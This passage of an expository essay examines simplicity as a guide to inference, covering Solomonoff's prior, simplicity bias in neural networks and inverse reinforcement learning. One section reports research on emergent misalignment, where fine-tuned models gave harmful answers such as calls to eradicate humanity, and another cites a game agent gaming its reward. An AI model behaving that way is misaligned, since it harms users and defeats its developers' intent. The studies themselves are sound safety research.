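If the likelihoods are equal, any preference for the simpler structure must come from the prior. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every hypothesis a computer could express. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) explains how it works.

Write the data as a string x of zeros and ones, and choose a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can carry out any computation if someone gives it the right program. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. Solomonoff's prior gives each program a weight of

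2^(−length of the program in bits)

so each extra bit halves the weight. The prior probability of x is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with x. (To avoid double counting, the sum leaves out any program that merely adds bits to a shorter one that already prints x.) This is roughly the chance that U would print x if its program consisted of random bits.

Suppose the data so far are ten zeros. A program that prints zeros forever is usually shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. A simplicity prior therefore gives the first program more weight and predicts another zero.

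Program length depends on the programming language, which here means the choice of U. The main result on this is the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The reason is that U can run any program written for V if it first reads a translator, and the translator has a fixed length. For very long strings, c is small by comparison. But it can easily matter when two hypotheses differ in length by only a few bits:

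| | Shortest program in language 1 | Shortest program in language 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure A | 100 bits | 112 bits |
| Structure B | 105 bits | 103 bits |
| Prior odds | 32 to 1 for A | 512 to 1 for B |

No length in the table changes by more than 12 bits, so the theorem holds with c = 12, but the order still reverses. The theorem guarantees the same order in both languages only if the lengths differ by more than 2c, or 24 bits here. A realistic translator may be thousands of bits long, so the guarantee would cover only very large differences. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that if we choose the string first and the two machines afterwards, the difference in its complexity can be any size. Neth describes "gruesome" machines on which a string of ten zeros followed by ones is simpler than a string of all zeros.

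Defenders of Solomonoff's prior reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. Neth grants that the predictions of any two such priors will almost surely converge. This convergence doesn't help with the sealed machine, because the one-coin and two-coin hypotheses already make the same predictions.

The reply has a problem even for prediction, because no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, so anyone who uses it has to approximate it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that for every computable method of prediction, there is a sequence that follows a definite rule but that the method never predicts better than guessing. The sequence is built one bit at a time, always adding the bit to which the method gives a lower probability. Different approximations can fail on different sequences, so Neth concludes that they may disagree forever.

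Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff's theory succeeds at prediction. The prior eventually learns any computable pattern because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, and other ways of distributing weight across all of them would also achieve this. Sterkenburg had already concluded in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) that the theory does not justify a preference for simplicity.

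Some decline in probability with program length is unavoidable, though. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most a million programs can each have a probability of one in a million or more, and every program beyond some length must have less. But this is true in every language, and it allows any order among the shorter programs, including the two an investigator is comparing.

Even in an agreed language, the shortest program may not use the most probable kind of mechanism. Suppose one program of 100 bits produces the data by mechanism A, and four programs of 102 bits produce the same data by mechanism B. The total weight of B is 4 × 2⁻¹⁰² = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the same as A's, so the two mechanisms are equally probable. With five such programs, B would be more probable.

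### Simplicity as shorthand for background facts

The philosopher Elliott Sober wrote in 1988 that an appeal to simplicity "is a surrogate for stating an empirical background theory". Norton agrees and illustrates the idea with bird tracks on a beach.

Background knowledge can explain judgements that we might attribute to a preference for simplicity. Suppose a single line of bird prints in the sand alternates left and right. It could come from one two-legged bird, or from two one-legged birds, one hopping behind the other in just the right places. We choose the single bird and might say we did so because it is simpler, but our knowledge that one-legged birds are rare explains the choice. Now suppose tracks criss-cross the sand in all directions. One busy bird could have made them all by walking, taking off and landing many times, and a rule that minimizes the number of birds would select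 that explanation. Most people would instead infer a flock, because they know that flocks are common.

Nineteenth-century astronomers made a similar choice with newly discovered comets. They first tried to fit a parabola to the comet's path, then an ellipse, and finally a hyperbola. They started with the parabola because they knew that most comets have very elongated orbits, which are almost indistinguishable from parabolas near the Sun. Simplicity alone would not have favoured the parabola over a circle, because both have a fixed eccentricity (the number that describes the shape of an orbit), which is 1 for a parabola and 0 for a circle.

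Background facts can also be wrong. Isaac Newton made it a rule to assign the same causes to the same effects as far as possible, and one of his examples was the light of a cooking fire and of the Sun. Norton suggests that Newton tacitly assumed that only burning could produce such intense light. Nuclear fusion, which powers the Sun, was unknown at the time.

Norton's view also explains how description length is sometimes a good guide. If a medium such as fog absorbs a signal, the logarithm of the signal's strength falls in a straight line with distance. If the signal instead weakens by spreading out through space, the logarithm of its strength falls in a straight line with the logarithm of distance. A physicist who knows which process is weakening the signal can choose the scale on which the true relationship is a straight line. The shortest description is then a good guess, but only because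 the physicist used the relevant facts to choose the language of description.

For the sealed machine, the relevant facts might come from opening other machines. Suppose engineers have opened 100 machines from the same production line and found one fair coin in 90 and two biased coins in 10. If the sealed machine is a random pick from that line, the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favour of one coin. If the counts were reversed, the odds would be 9 to 1 in favour of two. The same reasoning would apply to neural networks, or at least to the functions they compute, if training were known to favour simple functions.

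Norton's critics accept that background facts matter but deny that they are enough. Reiss (2019) argues in *What Are the Drivers of Induction?* that scientists also rely on theories that may be false. Early chemists inferred the crystal form of a whole substance from a single sample because they relied on René-Just Haüy's theory that each substance has only one characteristic form. The theory was wrong, so no fact supported the inference.

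Reiss also points to assumptions that researchers know are simplifications. He borrows an example from the statistician David Freedman, in which 17 of 100 people on probation are cited for breaking its rules. If the cases are independent, the standard error of that 17% is 3.8 percentage points. If each citation makes an officer more likely to issue another, the standard error could be 5.8 points. Neither model is exactly true, and whether one is good enough depends on what the researcher needs it for. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) similarly argues that the main disputes about induction concern its proper aims and standards, and that no particular facts can settle these disputes.

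These objections weaken Norton's claim about scientific reasoning in general more than his claim about simplicity. Even if scientists often reason from false theories, that is no reason to think the simplest structure is usually the real one. But the objections show that Norton's advice can be hard to follow. People have seen many birds, but nobody had seen inside a molecule when Dalton wrote his rules. An investigator in Dalton's position has only a theory to go on, and should be less confident in the answer.

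### Fewer changes of mind

In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (Kelly, 2005), the philosopher Kevin Kelly argues that starting with the simplest theory is the most efficient way to reach the truth, whatever it turns out to be. He does not claim that simple theories are more likely to be true, and he calls the standard justifications for preferring them "wishful, circular, or irrelevant".

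Suppose a system has an unknown number of hidden parts, each of which will eventually appear, but at an unknown time. An investigator must always state a current answer and must eventually settle on the right one. She could always answer with the number of parts seen so far. She could instead start by guessing that there is one part, but if nothing appears she must eventually drop that guess, because otherwise she would never reach the right answer for a system with no parts.

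| What happens | Changes of mind if she starts at 0 | Changes of mind if she starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No part ever appears | 0 | 1 |
| One part appears before she would give up on it | 1 | 0 |
| One part appears after she would have given up on it | 1 | 2 |

Starting at 1 is better in the second row, but the simple strategy has the better worst case. If the system has n parts, the simple strategy never needs more than n changes, while starting at 1 can need n + 1. Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, proves a general result of this kind. Choosing the simplest theory compatible with the data, and keeping it for as long as it remains the simplest, is necessary and sufficient to minimize worst-case losses, which include the number of false answers and the number and timing of changes of mind.

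Kelly compares preferring the simplest theory to driving away from your destination to get onto a motorway. The first turn is part of the best route, although it points the wrong way. Similarly, the current simplest theory may be false and need many more revisions. Kelly and Genin (2014) give an example from physics in *Complexity, Ockham's Razor, and Truth*. Physicists had assumed that the laws of nature do not distinguish left from right, and the discovery that this symmetry fails led to a Nobel Prize in 1957.

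*Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency* (2022) objects that the argument gives us no reason to trust what the simplest theory predicts. Engineers and doctors have to act on today's theory, and it doesn't help them much if their successors will need fewer revisions. *Occam's Razor*, a page of notes on the subject, finds some of the definitions of "complexity" and "faster" in Kelly's theorems unconvincing, but considers this fixable.

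The objection about prediction is serious, but Kelly's argument has a more basic problem when applied to hidden structures. It requires that the data eventually expose a wrong answer, and nothing the sealed machine prints will ever force anyone to change their mind about its coins. If one investigator says "one coin" and another says "two coins", neither will ever change their answer, even though at least one of them is wrong.

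### When the smallest structure is unique

A preference for simplicity may still not give a definite answer, because rival models can each be simpler in some respect, as Avogadro's pairs of atoms and Berzelius's single atoms were. In a few areas, though, mathematicians have proved that there is only one smallest structure.

One such area is the theory of finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads a string one symbol at a time. The current state and the symbol alone determine the next state, and the state it ends in determines whether it accepts the string. The set of strings it accepts is its *language*. Every language that some finite automaton accepts has exactly one smallest automaton, apart from the names of the states.

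Two strings are distinguishable if some continuation would make one acceptable and the other not. Any automaton for the language must be in different states after reading two distinguishable strings, because from the same state any continuation would give the same result for both. It therefore needs at least one state for each group of mutually indistinguishable strings. If it has exactly one state per group, the language determines every transition between states.

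The smallest automaton that accepts exactly the strings with an even number of 1s has two states, because it only needs to track whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. But a machine that counts 1s in a cycle of four and accepts at 0 and 2 recognises the same language, as does one that counts in a cycle of 1,000 and accepts at every even number. An investigator who had tested every possible string would know the smallest automaton for certain, but still would not know whether the real machine has two states, four or a thousand.

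Héctor Sussmann proved a similar theorem for neural networks in 1992. His networks have a single layer of hidden units between input and output. Each unit multiplies the inputs by a set of weights, adds a constant and applies the S-shaped function tanh. The output is

f(x) = c + v₁ tanh(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₙ tanh(wₙ·x + bₙ)

Sussmann showed that if a network computes f with as few hidden units as possible, then f determines all its weights, apart from two trivial changes. These are reordering the units and reversing the signs of all of a unit's weights and its bias together, which works because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A smallest network with three hidden units therefore has 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent versions, which an engineer would regard as the same design.

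This is a strong result because it recovers a network's inner weights from its outputs alone. But it requires the exact output for every input, and the real network must be the smallest one that produces those outputs. If the network may be larger, we can change its structure and weights without changing any output. For example, we can replace any hidden unit with two copies that have the same incoming weights, and divide its outgoing weight v between them in any proportion, such as 0.3v and 0.7v. We can also add two identical units whose outgoing weights are 5 and −5, so that they always cancel.

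We could tell the networks apart by disabling a unit. Disabling one of the two copies removes only part of v's contribution, whereas disabling the single unit in the smallest network removes all of it. Often no experiment is needed. For example, a programmer who trained a network with 100 hidden units knows that it has 100, even if ten would have been enough to compute the same function.

Uniqueness also depends on which structures we allow. Some automata allow several moves after the same symbol and accept a string if any series of moves leads to acceptance. A language can have several smallest automata of this kind, with different designs. Many modern networks replace tanh with a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In these networks, doubling a unit's incoming weights and its added constant while halving its outgoing weight doesn't change the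 output, so the weights are no longer unique even in the smallest network.

### The comma-free genetic code

A simple structure can fit the data exactly, have almost no adjustable parts, and still be wrong. In 1957 Francis Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel proposed such a structure for the genetic code. Biologists knew that genes are long chains of four kinds of chemical letter, which in RNA are A, C, G and U, and that proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid. Pairs of letters give only 16 combinations, too few for 20 amino acids, while triplets give 64, which seems too many.

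Another question was how a cell finds the start of each triplet, since the letters have no gaps or commas between them. Crick, Griffith and Orgel suggested that only some triplets stand for amino acids, and that starting in the wrong place always produces nonsense.

This requirement limits the number of codewords. AAA can't be one, because in AAAAAA a reader could find it starting at the wrong letter, and the same is true of CCC, GGG and UUU. That leaves 60 triplets. If GCU is a codeword, then GCUGCU also contains CUG and UGC at the wrong starting points, so neither of those can be a codeword. The 60 triplets fall into groups of three like this one, and each group can supply at most one codeword. The maximum is therefore

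(64 − 4) / 3 = 20

With the letters ordered A, C, G, U, a code reaches this maximum if it consists of all triplets whose middle letter comes later in that order than the first letter and no earlier than the third. There are 2 such triplets with C in the middle, 6 with G and 12 with U, for a total of 20. A triplet read from the wrong starting point either begins with two letters that don't go up in order or ends with two that do, so it is never a codeword.

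The proposal solved two problems at once and explained the number 20 without any adjustable constant. By MacKay's reasoning, this looks like strong evidence. A theory that predicted exactly 20 would be favoured by a factor of 64 over a rival that gave equal probability to every number of codewords from 1 to 64.

But theorists already knew the number and were looking for schemes that produced it, and they found several. If the order of the letters within a triplet made no difference, there would be 4 triplets with three letters the same, 12 with two the same and 4 with all different, which also makes 20. The physicist George Gamow had obtained 20 in another way in 1954, from the shapes of the gaps in the DNA molecule. At most one of these schemes could be right, so getting 20 was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Crick, Griffith and Orgel said they did not have much confidence in their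 code on theoretical grounds alone.

In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei made an artificial RNA that contained only the letter U and added it to an extract of bacterial cells. The extract produced a chain made only of the amino acid phenylalanine. UUU was therefore a codeword, though it was one of the four triplets that a comma-free code has to exclude. Biologists later found that 61 of the 64 triplets stand for amino acids, that most amino acids have more than one triplet, and that the other three triplets mark the end of a protein. Cells find the right triplets by starting at a particular point and counting off letters in threes.

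## Whether training favours simple functions

Norton holds that a preference for simplicity needs support from facts about the systems in question, such as how many machines from a production line contain a single coin. Researchers can get something close to such a count for neural networks by generating billions of them and checking whether simple functions turn up more often than complex ones. They can also train networks on data that many functions fit, and see which function each network learns. If trained networks tend to compute simpler functions than their training data require, they have a *simplicity bias*.

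### Networks with random weights

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied functions with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 zeros and ones, giving the output for each combination, describes a function completely. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

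Someone who drew ten billion of these functions, with every function equally likely, would almost certainly never draw the same one twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead drew up to ten billion sets of random weights for a network with two hidden layers of 40 units, and recorded which function each set computed. Some functions came up again and again. The function at rank r in order of frequency had a probability close to

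1 / (128 ln 2 × r)

The formula gives a probability of about 1.1% for the most common function and 1 in 89,000 for the thousandth most common. If it holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, though the sample could measure only the higher ones.

To see whether the common functions were simple, they needed a measure of complexity. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, so they used a stand-in based on a compression method by Lempel and Ziv. The method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into "words", starting a new word whenever the current stretch stops matching anything earlier in the string. For strings of 128 digits the complexity is

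K = 7 × (average number of words, reading forwards and backwards)

where 7 is log₂ 128. The function that copies its last input has the string 010101…, which splits into three words (0, then 1, then all the rest as a repeat), so K is 21. The two constant functions get the lowest value, 7. An irregular string needs many more words.

All the common functions had low K. This agrees with a general bound on the probability of a function f,

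P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b depend on the design of the network but not on f. If a is 1, this limit halves with each extra bit, like the weights in Solomonoff's prior. A simple function may still be rare, since this is only an upper limit, but most randomly drawn functions lie close to it. The theory behind the bound doesn't prove that networks are biased. It only gives the form that a bias would take, so the experiment was necessary.

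Like program length, K depends on a choice of language, here the order in which the 128 input combinations appear in the string. A scrambled order could make a simple function look complex. Valle Pérez and colleagues used numerical order, and found similar results with other measures, such as the size of the function's smallest logical formula and how often changing one input changes the output. The measures were broadly consistent, though not for every function.

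### The effect of training

Training changes a network's initial random weights, so the bias towards simple functions might not survive it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained networks on the correct outputs for 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. Each has a likelihood of 1, so the training data don't change the prior odds between them.

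But this prior is a measurable frequency. Suppose random weights produce one function 1 time in 10,000 and another 1 time in a billion. If both fit the training data, the odds are 100,000 to 1 in favour of the first.

Training adjusts weights step by step, using gradient descent, rather than picking them at random until a set fits. Mingard and colleagues therefore compared the functions that gradient descent reached from 1,000 random starting points with the Bayesian prediction. The prediction captured the main trends for target functions of different complexity and for training sets of different sizes.

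A further experiment tested whether the simplicity bias, rather than some other property of networks, explained the good performance. In networks with tanh units, a wider spread of starting weights weakens the bias. When the target function was simple, networks with a spread of 8 made far more errors on the unseen inputs than networks with a spread of 1. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose uniformly at random among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

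Even the weaker bias, with a spread of 8, made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This was not enough, because the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each function's probability is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If it is instead proportional to 2^(−0.9K), the functions with K = 120 have 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times the total probability of those with K = 20, although each simple function is still far more probable than each complex one.

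In the networks with a spread of 1, the bias towards simple functions roughly offset the much larger number of complex ones. Most functions drawn at random from these networks were therefore not especially simple, and the training data determined the level of complexity.

These results are the kind of background fact that Norton asks for, but they apply to particular network designs. Networks that replace negative numbers with zero keep almost the same bias whatever the spread of their weights. In networks that apply tanh instead, a wide spread weakens the bias, and adding layers then weakens it further. The bias also helps only when the target function is simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that networks trained on truly random functions did no better than guessing, and sometimes did worse.

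It is harder to say how far the results extend to large networks. On two standard image datasets, Mingard and colleagues again found that performance was worse when the simplicity bias was weaker, but those networks were too big for a full Bayesian calculation. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the training method introduces.

### When a network abandons a shortcut

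Classifiers often have several cues to choose from. A network that sorts photographs of birds into water birds and land birds can look at the bird or at the background. The background is easier, and usually right, but it fails for a duck on a lawn. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain which cue a network uses by treating learning as compression. To send someone the labels of N images, we could first send a hypothesis that predicts the labels and then send whatever the hypothesis leaves uncertain. The total cost in bits is

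(length of the hypothesis) + N × (average bits left per label)

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and leaves 0.8 bits per label to encode, while a more complex feature takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.2. With 500 images, the total is 500 bits for the shortcut and 1,100 for the complex feature. With 5,000 images, the totals are 4,100 and 2,000. The complex feature has the smaller total once there are more than 900/0.6, or 1,500, images. Marty and colleagues propose that a trained network changes cues at about the point where the hypothesis with the smallest total changes.

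They tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was at least 5. In one test, the digit's shape always matched the answer, and colour matched it 75% of the time. In another, they flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could be right at most 85% of the time. These images came from two equally common "environments". After the flipping, images labelled "at least 5" were coloured red in one environment and green in the other, so colour alone was useless. Each image also had a small watermark, one of 50 patterns for its environment. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could tell which colour code applied and get every label right.

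| Test | Cue | Highest possible accuracy | Bits left per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour | 75% | 0.81 |
| 1 | Shape | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | Shape | 85% | 0.61 |
| 2 | Watermark and colour | 100% | 0 |

The last column follows from the accuracies. If colour predicted the label correctly 95% of the time in the first test, it would leave only 0.29 bits per label unexplained, so the network should need nearly three times as many images before it switched from colour to shape.

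To find which cue a network relied on, Marty and colleagues shuffled one cue at a time among the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. In the first test, networks relied on colour when they had few training images and on shape when they had many. In the second, they relied on shape with an intermediate number of images and on the watermarks with more. Networks switched from colour to shape with fewer images when the colour cue was noisier, and needed more images to switch to the watermarks when the set of watermarks was larger. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed numbers of images at which networks switched cues had a correlation of 0.976.

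The correlation is impressive, but the measure of length must be interpreted carefully. Marty and colleagues estimated the length of each hypothesis by training a network on data in which only one cue was informative, and adding up its excess errors before it had learned the cue. A "short" hypothesis here is one the network learns from few examples. The result therefore shows that how quickly networks learn each cue separately predicts which cue they use when several are available. It doesn't show that the cues they use have short descriptions in any other language.

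The experiments also used only small networks and simple images. The networks moved gradually from one cue to the next, whereas in the theory they switch all at once.

In the first test, more data made the network more reliable because it stopped using colour. In the second, more data could make the network less reliable, because one that depends on memorized watermarks may fail on images from a new environment. A simplicity bias can therefore make a network rely on a misleading cue or keep it from doing so, depending on whether the misleading cue is simpler than the reliable one.

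*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues instead for a preference against simple solutions to hard problems. Evolution took millions of years to solve the problem of vision and engineers have worked on it for decades, so a trivial solution that seems to work probably exploits a quirk of the data. The paper also proposes using a deliberately weak network to detect shortcuts, since a cue that such a network can exploit is likely to be one. Background facts about the problem justify the preference here too.

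### Narrow and general misalignment

Researchers have recently applied similar reasoning to a safety problem in language models. Betley and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) only on insecure code, it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including calls to eradicate humanity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how others have since produced this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, with bad medical advice and many other kinds of data.

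Suppose a model is fine-tuned only on bad medical advice. It could fit the data with a narrow rule, to give bad advice on medical questions, or a general one, to give bad advice on everything. The general rule is shorter because it leaves out the condition about medicine. Both rules predict the training answers equally well, so on the compression account more data of the same kind would never favour the narrow rule, but examples of good advice on other subjects would. If the condition takes 50 bits to state, and each good answer takes 2 more bits to encode under the general rule than under the narrow one, the narrow rule gives the shorter total description once there are more than 25 such examples.

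Some evidence suggests that training favours the general rule. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that Soligo and colleagues had found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. To look for less harmful solutions, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, using different schedules for the size of the training steps. No schedule produced a model that fitted the data as well but behaved meaningfully better on other questions. They varied only the schedule, so other methods might still find a narrow solution.

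Efficiency and stability may not amount to simplicity. A solution might be efficient because a small change to the weights produces it, and stable because small disturbances to the weights don't undo it. Both properties depend on the model's weights before fine-tuning, so a rule that is easy to reach from one model may be hard to reach from another, even though the rule's length in English is the same in both cases.

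Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, offers a definition of simplicity that is closer to stability. It assigns each solution a *learning coefficient* λ, which is low when the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss. With n training examples, the theory penalizes a solution by approximately

n × loss + λ log n

If two solutions have the same loss but their coefficients differ by 1, the odds after 1,000 examples are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the solution with the lower coefficient. *Patterning* (2026) uses the coefficient to decide between solutions with equal loss. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that a lower coefficient does not mean fewer parameters, and that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning and does not apply directly to gradient descent.

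At least one set of measurements doesn't fit this idea of simplicity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity before any fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding activity along them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. A low learning coefficient would normally go with flat directions in the loss, but the loss had none among these directions and curved about seven times as steeply as in a comparable random set.

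These interventions suggest another explanation: the general behaviour is easy to learn because the model already contains most of what it needs. Two other findings fit this. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gave models a fixed instruction during fine-tuning, and found that what they learned spread less widely the further that instruction was from their default character. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment spread less between subjects on tasks that the original model did poorly, though the comparison covered only six tasks. This may be because well-learned tasks share more of their computation across subjects.

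We could still call the general solution simple relative to what the model has already learned. Marty and colleagues likewise suggest that earlier training makes complex features easier to learn. But then "simple" means little more than "easy for this model to learn", so simplicity can't independently explain why the model learned that solution.

The general solution may also be less general than its name suggests. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data. More distant prompts drew less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They averaged groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, so the relationship for single prompts may be weaker, just as Robinson's correlations were weaker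 for individuals than for states. But a model that followed the rule "give bad advice on everything" should not show this pattern.

The form of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. They also compared the direction in which each kind of fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activity. In one model, the shifts for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but the shifts for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

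Domingues and colleagues found a related problem with the usual practice of scoring these models by a single percentage of misaligned answers. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall percentage could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased. Because the percentage combines all these behaviours, it may reflect several different changes rather than one "general solution".

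The claim of stability also has a limit. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that further training on a small number of correct answers suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had produced, even when those answers came from another subject. Training seems to reach broad misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment, but the measurements don't establish that simplicity is the reason.

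### Simple functions with complicated mechanisms

Even where networks clearly favour simple functions, their mechanisms may not be simple. The complexity measure K depends only on the 128 outputs, not on how many parts the network uses to produce them.

Suppose a machine has ten wires between a switch and a lamp, and each wire is connected or cut with equal probability. The lamp turns on and off with the switch if at least one wire is connected, which is true of 1,023 of the 1,024 possible arrangements. Random wiring therefore almost always produces this function, which is about as simple as a function can be. But only ten of those 1,023 arrangements use a single wire, so about 99% of the machines that compute the function have more connected wires than they need.

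Something similar may be true of neural networks. A function's probability under random weights is the share of weight settings that compute it, so a function can be common because many different mechanisms compute it. Many of these mechanisms could contain redundant parts, such as duplicate units or pairs that cancel. Training might remove or keep these parts, and we can't infer which from a preference for simple functions. Researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out.

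Neuroscientists train recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another so that the network can remember earlier inputs, on tasks like those they give to animals. They treat the mechanism each network learns as a hypothesis about circuits in the brain. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 40 networks to keep a running total of one of two noisy signals, with a cue to show which one. The networks started from different random weights, with four different spreads, but all learned essentially the same mechanism. Each had two lines of nearly stationary states, one for each signal, and the position along the line stored the total.

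This mechanism is simple and easy to interpret, so ordinary training may favour simple mechanisms on tasks of this kind. But it is not the only one that works. Qian and Pehlevan trained further networks to minimize

(error on the task) + c × (similarity to the first network)

where c sets the strength of the penalty. They measured similarity by how well a linear function of the new network's activity could predict the first network's activity, leaving out the activity that directly produces the output. If they had measured the prediction in the other direction, a network could have lowered its score by keeping the old mechanism and adding irrelevant activity.

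The alternative networks did the task with oscillating activity instead of storing the total as a position along a line. In a second task, which required remembering the latest settings of three on-off switches, ordinary networks held each combination of settings in its own stable state, while the alternative networks held them in constantly changing activity. The alternative networks outperformed the ordinary ones on some difficult conditions outside the training range.

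The agreement among the 40 ordinary networks shows only that this kind of training reliably finds their mechanism. A neuroscientist who saw only those networks might mistakenly conclude that the task requires it, and brains may learn in other ways. Brain recordings during memory tasks often show activity that changes over time, which fits poorly with a fixed stable state. The alternative networks may not match the brain either, since Qian and Pehlevan selected them for differing from the first network, not for matching recordings.

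## Inferring goals from choices

A person's choices may not reveal their goals, just as a network's outputs may not reveal its mechanism. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer goals from choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a computer searches for the behaviour that produces the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function.

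One reason to infer goals from choices is that hand-written rewards often go wrong. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite a boat-racing game in which a program got a high score by crashing round in circles without ever finishing the course. Another reason is that goals carry over to new situations better than habits do. If a road closes, someone who knows a taxi driver's destination can find another route, which someone who has only memorized the driver's turns can't do.

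### Rewards for a rational chooser

The task is easiest if the person always takes the best action. Many methods also allow for random mistakes. Under the usual assumption, *Boltzmann rationality*, the odds of choosing A over B are

e^(β(R(A) − R(B)))

where R is the reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If someone picks tea over coffee three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, so β(R(tea) − R(coffee)) is ln 3, or about 1.1.

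Even then, different rewards can explain the same choices. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the odds unchanged, and so does adding the same amount to every reward. These changes matter little because they preserve the order of preference. A driver who takes the only road out of town reveals little about where she wants to go, but researchers can resolve that ambiguity by watching her in other towns.

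Rewards can also include penalties that add up to the same total whatever someone does. Suppose one chess player cares only about winning. A second player cares about winning too, but she also loses 3 points of reward whenever an opponent takes one of her two bishops, and 3 points for each bishop she still has when the game ends. Leaving aside pawns promoted to bishops, these penalties total 6 points in every game, so if she plans right to the end she will play exactly like the first player. If she looks only a few moves ahead, she will protect her bishops too much. What we can infer about her rewards from her choices therefore depends on how she plans.

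Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random, but people often make the same mistake repeatedly. If a man stays up too late every night and regrets it every morning, under this model each late night raises the estimated probability that he prefers being tired.

### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

Mindermann and Armstrong therefore describe a person by two hidden parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The *planner* p turns any reward function into a *policy*, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation. All of the person's skills, biases and blind spots belong to the planner. A pair is compatible with the person's actual policy π if

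p(R) = π

The observer in this setting already knows the whole policy, so further observation can't help.

Suppose a weak chess player has three possible moves. The best would give her a 60% chance of winning, a mediocre one 40% and a blunder 10%. She plays the mediocre move and eventually loses. All of these pairs predict that move:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | Looks two moves ahead, misses the best move and picks what seems best for her goal |
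| To lose | Looks two moves ahead, misses the best move and picks what seems worst for her goal |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Always picks the most rewarding move |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | Always picks the least rewarding move |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of moves, whatever the reward |

The move does rule out some pairs. A perfect player who wanted to lose would have blundered, for example.

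The last three rows have counterparts for every possible policy. In the rational pair, the reward is 1 for whatever action the policy takes in each situation and 0 for every other action, so a planner that always picks the highest reward reproduces the policy. The perfectly anti-rational pair reverses the sign of that reward and uses a planner that always picks the lowest. The indifferent planner has the policy built in and follows it whatever the reward is. Mindermann and Armstrong call these three pairs *degenerate*.

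The indifferent planner would produce the same policy with any reward, so every reward function is compatible with every policy. An observer therefore can't infer anything about the reward from the policy without making some assumption about the planner.

The assistant then has no safe policy. Suppose it must choose between two actions, one worth 1 and the other −1, without knowing which is which. If it always picks the same one, it may finish 2 points below the best result. If it tosses a coin, it will be 1 point below on average. Mindermann and Armstrong use a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

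### How short the wrong answers are

Mindermann and Armstrong show that the degenerate pairs of planner and reward are among the shortest to describe, so a simplicity prior over pairs favours them.

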